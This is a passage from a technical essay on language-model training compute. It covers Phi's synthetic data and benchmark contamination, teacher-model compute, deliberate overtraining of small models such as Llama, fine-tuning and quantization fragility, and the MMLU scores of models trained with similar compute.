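Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text is easier to learn from as well as cleaner. A person may solve a mathematics problem on scratch paper and then write up the solution with the answer first. A model that learns from that page has to predict the answer before seeing any of the steps. When a language model writes a solution one token at a time, the steps appear in an order that another model can follow.

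The final mixture repeated the synthetic text many times:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Books, papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Microsoft's own experiments support repeating synthetic text many times. With total tokens held fixed, models that made 12 passes over a set of synthetic text scored higher on MMLU than models that made 4 passes and used fresh web pages for the rest of their training.

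Synthetic text alone was not enough, however. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text, with over 20 passes through each source, and compared it with Phi-3-medium. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, a coding test, and 4.9 points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 14.8 points lower on the trivia test TriviaQA. Replacing half the synthetic text with rewritten web pages cut the trivia loss to 7.7 points.

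To choose the final mixture, Microsoft ran shorter tests of a trillion tokens each, mostly with 7-billion-parameter models. An even split between synthetic text, web pages and rewritten pages scored an average of 2.2 points below the chosen mixture. A version with more synthetic text scored an average of 0.8 points above it, but Microsoft chose less synthetic text to keep more factual knowledge. These results don't contradict Kang and colleagues, who saw higher loss with too much textbook-style text, because Microsoft was measuring exam scores rather than loss.

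Phi-4's pretraining, plus training on 250 billion more tokens from longer documents, took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that training took 21 days on 1,920 Nvidia H100 chips. The two figures are consistent, and together they imply that the chips ran at about a quarter of their peak speed.

The scaling formula with the corrected constants predicts a loss of 2.00 for a model of Phi-4's size and token count, slightly worse than the 1.97 it predicts for Chinchilla. Phi-4 nevertheless scored 17 points higher on MMLU. Some of that gain came from post-training and newer methods, but none of it could have come from a better split between parameters and tokens.

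### How a student can beat its teacher

GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that was Phi-4's teacher, is much stronger overall and scored higher on 11 of the 13 tests that Abdin and colleagues report. Phi-4 did better on the other two, scoring 56.1% against 50.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 80.4% against 74.6% on MATH.

This is possible because the student learns from selected teacher answers rather than typical ones. If a teacher gets a question right 60% of the time, the most common of 15 answers is right 79% of the time, even if all the wrong answers agree. Training on that answer can therefore give the student a better target than a typical teacher answer would. But if the teacher usually makes the same mistake on a question, voting selects that mistake. Running generated code against tests also removes mistakes. Human sources help too, because a model can turn the reasoning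 in a scientific paper into an exercise even if it couldn't work out that reasoning unaided. Abdin and colleagues found human-written questions considerably more useful than synthetic ones.

Post-training added information that didn't come from the teacher. Some tokens in a solution make the model much more or much less likely to reach the right answer. Microsoft found them by stopping a solution at various points, having the model finish it many times, and checking the results against a known answer. It then trained Phi-4 to prefer the helpful token to the harmful one. This step raised Phi-4's GPQA score from 47.3% to 53.6%, above GPT-4o's. On MATH, Phi-4 had already passed GPT-4o after ordinary fine-tuning on about 8 billion tokens, which took less than 0.1% of its pretraining compute.

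Phi-1 had also scored higher than its teacher, GPT-3.5, on HumanEval, with 50.6% against 47%. In both cases the student model outscored the teacher on tasks with checkable answers, and its training data included plenty of practice material for those tasks.

### Contamination and narrow training

The most common objection to the Phi results is that the training text may contain test questions or close copies of them. Even without such copies, a developer can generate so much text in the style of a test that the score overstates the model's general ability.

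Gunasekar and colleagues tested whether contamination explained phi-1's score on HumanEval. A search for long matching phrases found no real overlap between the training exercises and HumanEval, so they then looked for exercises that resembled its problems in meaning and program structure. At their strictest setting, they removed 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises and repeated the fine-tuning. The HumanEval score fell from 50.6% to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% they measured for StarCoder with its helpful prompt. They concluded that contamination didn't explain the result.

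The breakdown by problem in "Textbooks Are All You Need" is less favourable to phi-1. On the 71 HumanEval problems with a very close match among its training exercises, phi-1 solved 58 and StarCoder 41. On the other 93, phi-1 solved 25 and StarCoder 27. Phi-1 retrained without the close matches solved 30 of those 93, so the exercises taught some general skill. But phi-1 clearly led StarCoder only on problems that resembled its exercises.

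Microsoft also had a separate team write 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues called phi-1's score "significantly higher", but a one-point difference on 50 problems doesn't support that. The test does support the claim that phi-1 roughly matched StarCoder on short Python tasks with 220 times less compute. It is weak evidence of general coding ability, since phi-1 handles only Python, knows few specialised libraries, and gets noticeably worse when the prompt has grammatical errors. StarCoder's 15-billion-parameter successor scored 46.3% on HumanEval, still below phi-1, but beat it by almost 11 points on MBPP, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

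Outside researchers Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner test for mathematics in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. In timed trials, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so harder questions should not explain a model's lower score on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size and version, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

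Phi-2's score was 6% lower on the new problems, but it still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B. So its GSM8K score was inflated, but most of its apparent efficiency on school mathematics was real. Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked questions explain all the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further, but the relationship was loose, and developers can also overfit by collecting similar problems or choosing the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark.

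Microsoft Research had already responded to the leakage concern when it released phi-2, months before GSM1k. It pointed to phi-1's decontamination study and said that phi-2 also beat Mistral 7B and the Llama 2 models on average in private internal tests, which outsiders can't check. For Phi-4, the company improved its filter for overlapping text. Such filters can still miss rephrased questions, as Abdin and colleagues concede, and this is a particular problem for a training set full of rewritten material.

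Their better reply was to test Phi-4 on 78 problems from the American school mathematics contests of November 2024, held after they had collected all the training data. Three candidate versions of Phi-4 each averaged above 89 points out of 150, where a blank paper earns 37.5, and the final version outscored much larger models. QwQ, a model that produces long chains of reasoning, scored 124.5, but it has more than twice as many parameters and generated four times as many tokens.

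Given the contest result, Phi-4 probably didn't get its mathematics scores by memorising answers. Its training could still have been narrow, because new contest problems closely resemble old ones. On PhiBench, a broader set of original questions that Microsoft's team wrote, Phi-4 scored 56.2, below GPT-4o-mini's 58.7, even though it beat that model by 15 points on GPQA. Phi-4 was also weak at following exact instructions, scoring 63.0 on IFEval, while Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 2.5 14B scored 78.7. Abdin and colleagues attribute this weakness partly to their synthetic text, which focused on questions and reasoning.

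### Weak recall of facts

Microsoft's own *Phi-3 Technical Report* acknowledges that Phi-3-mini has poor factual knowledge, and attributes its low TriviaQA score to the model being too small to store many facts. Educating Silicon cites research at Meta which found that models can store at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter. That would limit Phi-3-mini to less than a gigabyte.

On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3.0, compared with 20.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 39.4 for GPT-4o. Phi-3-medium had scored 7.6. Abdin and colleagues say the drop partly reflects better behaviour, because they trained Phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong. In their example, a model that answers every question and gets 6% right scores 6, while one that attempts only 6% of the questions and gets half of those right scores 5.6, despite giving far fewer false answers.

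That can explain small differences, and Phi-4 did score higher before this training. But it can't explain the 36-point gap with GPT-4o, because small models answer at most 5% to 10% of these questions correctly. A search tool would help with missing facts, but Abdin and colleagues expect the model to still invent some. In their experiment with only synthetic text, trivia scores fell, which suggests that both the choice of text and the model's size contribute to the problem.

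### The teacher's compute

A FLOP count for a Phi model covers its own training, but not the compute used to generate its synthetic training text or the much larger amount used to train the model that generated the text.

Generating the 1.2 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks and exercises for phi-1 would have taken roughly 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP (2 × 175 billion × 1.2 billion). This assumes 2 FLOP per parameter for each generated token and uses the 175 billion parameters that Gunasekar and colleagues list for GPT-3.5, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. Since the listed size matches GPT-3's, GPT-3's training compute can stand in for GPT-3.5's.

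| Item | FLOP | Multiple of phi-1's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Training phi-1 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Generating its synthetic text | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Training StarCoder | 9.3 × 10²² | 220 |
| Training the teacher | 3.1 × 10²³ | 750 |

Counting the compute used to generate phi-1's synthetic training text halves its compute advantage over StarCoder, to a factor of about 110. If all the compute used to train the teacher model is counted, phi-1 took more than three times as much compute as StarCoder. The estimate for generation is probably low because it excludes prompts and discarded text.

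In general, the ratio of generation compute to the student's training compute is one third of (teacher's parameters ÷ student's parameters) × (tokens generated ÷ tokens trained on). For Phi-4, a hypothetical teacher with 100 billion active parameters that wrote 400 billion tokens would add about 9% to the training compute. But with drafts, critiques and repeated answers, the teacher could easily generate ten times as many tokens as the developers kept, and generation would then take about as much compute as training Phi-4.

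Later small models depend on teacher models in post-training too. Phi-4-Mini has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) found that the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, rose from 10.0% to 43.3% after distillation from stronger reasoning models, and to 50.0% after further training on preferred answers. Microsoft also fine-tuned the full Phi-4 on long worked solutions, and *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) showed that most general scores improved along with reasoning.

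Some developers train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which requires running the teacher on all the training text. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning text left Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model repetitive and prone to endless answers, and that this kind of distillation helped. The teacher, Magistral Small 1.2, has 24 billion parameters. Running it takes 48 billion operations per token and training the student takes 18 billion, so nearly three quarters of the compute at this stage is used to run the teacher.

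Whether a forecast should count the compute used to train the teacher depends on what is being forecast. An estimate of what a company could build next year with 10²¹ FLOP should leave it out if the company can already use the teacher, because the company would need compute only to generate the text and train the student. Generating the text can take substantial compute, and it doubled the total for phi-1. A comparison between two students of the same teacher can also ignore the teacher's training.

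A forecast of how quickly the strongest models will improve has to account for phi-1's dependence on a stronger model. Nobody could have trained phi-1 this way in 2019 with the same 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, because no model could yet have written its textbooks. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. It can still filter and vote on its own models' answers, but phi-1's 220-fold compute saving relative to StarCoder is a poor guide to how much that would save.

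When calculating the total compute behind a technology, it is best to divide the teacher model's training compute among all its uses. If a thousand student models equally shared the estimated compute used to train GPT-3.5, each share would be about three quarters of the compute used to train phi-1.

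## Llama and the deliberate overtraining of small models

Microsoft deliberately overtrained Phi-3-mini, as most developers of small models now do. The compute-optimal split between model size and training text does not account for the compute needed to run the model after training. A developer who expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text. Meta's Llama models made this practice common.

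### Lifetime cost

Training takes about 6N FLOP per token, and running the finished model takes about 2N. The compute a model needs over its lifetime is therefore:

C_lifetime = 6ND + 2NU

U is the number of tokens the model processes in use, counting prompts and answers. A smaller N lowers both terms, but the developer has to raise D to reach the same loss.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss they wanted and searched for the N and D with the lowest lifetime cost. In one example, a developer wants a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 13 billion parameters, and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it. Their constants, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' original ones, give these costs:

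| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Compute for 2 trillion tokens of use | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Lifetime total | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes 16% more compute to train but 17% less over its lifetime. Its total compute falls below the larger model's once use passes about 590 billion tokens. The argument doesn't depend on the questionable original constants, because it also holds with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. Under the refit, a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model needs only 260 billion training tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model matches it with 577 billion, and the lifetime saving rises to 28%.

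Heavier use favours an even smaller model. Sardana and colleagues recommend matching a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model with one of 16.4 billion parameters if it will process 5 trillion tokens for users, and one of 13.6 billion if it will process 10 trillion.

Counting FLOP understates the advantage of overtraining a small model, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than in training. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% when generating. On those assumptions and at 2023 rental prices, the cheapest model that matched the 30-billion-parameter model over 5 trillion tokens of use had 8.6 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, or about 1,400 tokens per parameter. It cut the total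 cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. The 1% figure is at the low end, so a company that serves many users at once would probably save less.

Developers have other reasons to prefer small models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) mentions memory limits and customer adoption, and notes that a compute budget is often flexible because a developer can train for longer. Memory limits are less flexible. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too much for any ordinary graphics card.

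### Three generations of Llama

Meta released the first Llama models in February 2023. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted the best performance at various levels of inference compute, rather than to minimize training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but Touvron, Lavril and colleagues found that their own 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

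| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | February 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 150 | 4.0 × 10²² |
| Llama 13B | February 2023 | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² |
| Llama 33B | February 2023 | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Llama 65B | February 2023 | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
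| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

In each generation, Meta trained all the models on similar amounts of text. The largest ended up fairly close to the compute-optimal ratio and the smallest far above it. (Meta's later report gives Llama 2 only 1.8 trillion tokens, which would lower its ratios by a tenth.)

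Llama 13B used a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, had less than a tenth as many parameters, and could run on a single graphics chip. It still beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which Touvron and colleagues had scores for both models. It led by a wide margin on BoolQ (78.1% to 60.5%) and a very small one on HellaSwag (79.2% to 78.9%). GPT-3 was slightly ahead on PIQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Llama 13B also led on both parts of the RACE reading test and on Natural Questions.

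Llama 13B's advantage over GPT-3 must have come at least partly from factors the loss formula leaves out, such as better-filtered text and the improvements in model design that Meta took from other developers' work since 2020. With the refit constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.05 for Llama 13B and 2.01 for GPT-3, and using the original constants also gives GPT-3 the lower loss. GPT-3 was badly undertrained, but it had four times the compute. Llama's long training on extra text brought it close enough to GPT-3 for these other factors to put it ahead.

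Meta took the overtraining of small models much further with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the 405-billion-parameter model as approximately compute-optimal. It was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, close to the optimum of 41 that Meta estimated in its scaling study. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on almost 50 times as many tokens per parameter. Under Meta's scaling law, the best use of the small model's compute would have been to train a model with roughly 60 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens.

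Overtraining the largest model in the same way would have required far more text. Under the refit, a model with half the compute-optimal number of parameters needs 2.5 times the tokens to reach the same loss. A 200-billion-parameter substitute for Llama 3 405B would therefore have needed about 40 trillion tokens, but Meta had collected only about 15 trillion.

Even after long training, the small model scored below the larger ones. After fine-tuning, the three Llama 3 models scored 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3% on MMLU, from smallest to largest. Meta also used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, so part of the 8-billion-parameter model's ability depends on compute that isn't counted in its own training total.

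Whether the 8-billion-parameter model saves compute overall depends on how much people use it. Under the refit, the model that needs the least training compute to reach the same loss has 34 billion parameters. It takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP less to train but 5.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP more for each token in use. The smaller model makes up the difference after about 11 trillion tokens, or about 10 trillion with the original constants. That is a lot for one company's product, but Meta let anyone download the model, so the total covers all its users. For many of them, a 34-billion-parameter model would have been too large to run.

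### Whether extra text keeps helping

Most of the runs behind the original scaling law used fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so Meta could not be sure that the law would hold at 1,900. Two groups tested directly whether it would.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Across that range, loss kept falling and average scores on a large set of tasks kept rising. Only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the largest, with 6 billion parameters, was trained on 20 per parameter.

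The paper presents the continued fall in loss at 10,000 tokens per parameter as evidence against the minimum model size that the loss formula implies for any target loss. This evidence is weak because the formula also predicts that loss will keep falling forever by ever smaller amounts, so the result is compatible with such a minimum.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, asked whether small experiments could predict the loss of an overtrained model. They assumed that the exponents for size and text are equal, so α = β, and rewrote the loss formula in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N:

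L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

The exponent η is half of α. In this form, M changes the multiplier on the compute term but not the rate at which loss falls with compute. On a logarithmic chart of reducible loss against compute, models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and models trained on 640 should therefore follow parallel lines. Gadre and colleagues saw this pattern on three web text datasets.

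The equation also shows how much overtraining raises the loss. At equal compute, a model with r times the best ratio has a reducible loss (r^η + r^(−η))/2 times the minimum. If α is one third, overtraining by a factor of 32 raises the reducible loss by 17%, and the model uses 2.6 times as much compute as a model trained at the best ratio would need to reach the same loss. That factor is the same at any compute budget.

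Gadre and colleagues fitted the equation to five small models that took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total to train. They then used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with 300 times that compute on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter. The prediction was off by 0.7%. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, that error is equivalent to about 15% more or less compute, which is small compared with the penalty itself.

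Sardana and colleagues were less successful. When they fitted the usual formula only to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of extra text at higher ratios. Even when they included all the runs, the formula fitted the smallest model's long runs poorly. The two results are compatible, because one of Gadre and colleagues' five small models was overtrained, with 320 tokens per parameter. A developer planning an overtrained model should include at least one overtrained run in its small experiments.

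Task scores were harder to predict than loss. For the overtrained model, the predicted average error rate over 17 tasks was within 3.6% of the actual rate. Predictions for individual tasks could be much less accurate. For a compute-optimal model with 6.9 billion parameters, the predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text.

### Harder to fine-tune

Those experiments stopped at the end of pretraining, but nearly everyone uses models that have also had post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that extra pretraining can make the final model worse. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better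 than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on the ARC science questions. Overall, it had dropped to the level of a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They argue that as pretraining continues, the model improves but becomes more sensitive, so later changes to its parameters do more damage. To test this, they trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more harm to models trained for longer, and past some point the harm outweighed the benefit of the extra text. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

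The problem appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether larger models are less susceptible or just hadn't been trained long enough.

The cause of catastrophic overtraining is also disputed. The learning rate falls during pretraining, so a later version of OLMo-1B differs from an earlier one in more than its token count. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling learning rate is responsible because it leaves the model in a sharper region, where loss rises more steeply when the parameters change. In their tests on four models with a billion parameters each, fine-tuning with smaller steps also preserved more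 of the original abilities, even among models that had learned the new task equally well.

The learning rate probably doesn't explain all of the damage. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero at the end of every run in their small-scale experiments, and more training still made models more fragile. But the damage seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the amount of text. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a higher peak learning rate, or an optimiser that avoids sharp regions, made 60-million-parameter models less sensitive to later fine-tuning.

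### Losses at low precision

People who choose a small model to save memory often shrink it further by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to 4. Rounding the parameters raises the loss, and several experiments suggest that the increase is largest in overtrained models.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens, then quantized them (*Scaling Laws for Precision*, 2024). Quantization increased the loss by an amount that grew roughly as a power of tokens per parameter, and exponentially as they removed bits. For the smallest models at the lowest precision, more pretraining eventually made the quantized model worse.

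*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern in over 1,500 quantized versions of open models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its fitted law predicts that 4-bit quantization would raise the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens by 0.4. An increase that large would more than cancel the benefit of overtraining a model like Llama 3 8B, since under the refit, all of that model's training beyond 20 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by only about 0.14. But the models used to fit the law had seen at most 206 billion tokens, so the prediction extrapolates to more than 60 times as much training data.

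Later measurements on models trained for far longer suggest a different cause, the drop in learning rate. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) followed SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, through 11 trillion tokens. Quantization error rose early in training, then stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant. It jumped only when the learning rate fell at the end. In a controlled test, they trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The quantization error was about the same each time.

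This is good evidence against the prediction of ever-growing damage, though in a 70-million-parameter model the error still rose slowly with more text. It also matches Rofin and colleagues' account of fine-tuning, since any change to the parameters, including rounding, should harm a model in a sharp region. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reduced the error by keeping the learning rate higher or averaging several versions of a model, so a developer can limit the damage without shortening the training.

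### Small models in 2025 and 2026

Since Llama 3, several developers have trained models on well over 1,900 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how large a model each developer could have trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
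| OLMo 2 1B | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 4,000 | 2.4 × 10²² | 14 billion |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 55 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 41 billion |
| Phi-4-Mini | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 1,300 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 31 billion |
| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 77 billion |

Overtraining is no longer limited to small models. Trinity Large, the mixture-of-experts model from the first section, was trained on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter. Patel and Han wrote in September 2026 that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained relative to Chinchilla's ratio, which would be about 2,000 tokens per parameter. They cite no source for this claim, and the leading companies rarely publish the numbers needed to check it.

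Patel and Han give two reasons for the trend: the cost of serving users and the cost of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write huge numbers of answers during its own training. By the count in the first section, each token it writes there takes up to 10N FLOP, including the update. With R such tokens, the lifetime cost becomes:

C_lifetime = N × (6D + 10R + 2U)

A token in reinforcement learning thus takes up to five times as much compute as a token in ordinary use, and the developer spends that compute before releasing the model. Much of the work is generating tokens, which uses chips inefficiently. So a developer planning a long reinforcement learning stage has a reason to overtrain even if few people will use the model. Reasoning models also increase U, because they write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

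### Weaker than its compute, stronger than its size

Estimates of an overtrained model's capability are too high if they are based on its training compute and too low if they are based on its size. Llama 3 8B, for example, took more compute to train than Chinchilla. Anyone who assumed that this compute was split optimally between parameters and data would infer a model with 60 to 80 billion parameters and overestimate its capability, because a compute-optimal model could have reached the same loss as Llama 3 8B with a fifth to half of the compute.

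Parameter count alone understates the capability of Llama 3 8B. A compute-optimal model with 8 billion parameters would have trained on about 160 billion tokens, and Llama 3 8B trained on 94 times as many. Under the refit, the extra training gives it the same loss as a compute-optimal model trained with 17 times the compute of the compute-optimal 8-billion-parameter model.

Undertrained models such as Gopher are also less capable than their compute would have allowed, but they are weaker than their size suggests. A FLOP total alone isn't enough to tell whether a model was undertrained or overtrained. If the developer publishes the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D, the loss formula can correct for most of the difference, at least between models with similar training text and recipes.

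## Released models with similar compute, from 2020 to 2026

Correcting for how compute is split between parameters and tokens works only for models trained on similar text with similar methods, and released models rarely share both. Developers also choose different architectures and post-training. Together, these choices have led to very different test scores from roughly the same compute.

### Sixteen models, from 34% to 85%

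Each model in the table took between 3.0 × 10²³ and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is one to three times as much as GPT-3. Most of them have scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
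| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
| PaLM 62B | 2022 | 62 billion | 800 billion | 13 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 53.7% |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 34.2% |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 44.8% |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | 3.9 × 10²³ | – |
| Llama 65B | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.4% |
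| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6% |
| Phi-3-medium | 2024 | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 340 | 4.0 × 10²³ | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2024 | 3 billion | 18 trillion | 6,000 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 2,600 | 7.6 × 10²³ | 74.2% |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 14 billion | 10 trillion | 710 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 62.6% |
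| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 9,000 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 3 billion active, 30 billion in all | 36 trillion | 12,000 | 6.5 × 10²³ | 81.4% |

The scores for GPT-3, Gopher, Google's PaLM and Llama 65B come from Touvron and colleagues. OPT-175B's score and PaLM's token count come from *OPT-IML* (2022), a Meta study of instruction tuning. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the scores for Llama 3 8B and all the Qwen models, and says that Qwen3 was trained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5. The Phi scores are Microsoft's own.

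OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 180 billion tokens and a learning-rate schedule lasting 300 billion, so the model probably saw much of its text twice. *OPT-IML* counts only the 180 billion, which would lower the compute to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware records are more consistent with 300 billion. Training used 992 chips for about 34 days, at up to 147 trillion operations per second each, or as much as 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total.

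The developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, had planned a single pass over 341 billion tokens. According to *BLOOM* (2022), they read the Chinchilla scaling law during training and added 25 billion repeated tokens, which raised the ratio from 1.9 to 2.1 tokens per parameter. They tested the model mainly on language understanding, translation and summarisation, so the table has no MMLU score for it. The developers of GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model, had their hardware for only 60 days. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that the model's MMLU score was still rising when the time ran out. Half of the training text was Chinese, which probably helped little on an exam in English.

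Differences in compute explain only a small part of the 51-point range. In the first Llama family, the 65-billion-parameter model used twice as much compute as the 33-billion-parameter model and scored 63.4% on MMLU, compared with 57.8%. Among the small Qwen3 models, doubling compute added four to eight points. At those rates, the table's threefold range of compute accounts for 6 to 13 points. Seven of the scored models used between 3.0 and 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP, yet their scores range from 34.2% to 78.0%.

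### The same score from very different amounts of compute

Models with nearly the same MMLU score can also differ greatly in compute. All five models in the next table scored between 65% and 70%.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10²² | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 18 trillion | 6,000 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 65.6% |
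| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6% |
| PaLM 540B | 540 billion | 800 billion | 1.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 69.3% |

PaLM 540B took about 34 times as much compute as Phi-3-mini. The split between parameters and tokens does not explain this gap. PaLM was trained on far too few tokens for its size, but Phi-3-mini was also inefficient because it was trained on too many tokens for its size. By the loss formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, PaLM used 1.7 times the compute that its predicted loss required, and Phi-3-mini used 3.3 times. If both had reached their predicted losses with the best split, the ratio would have been about 66.

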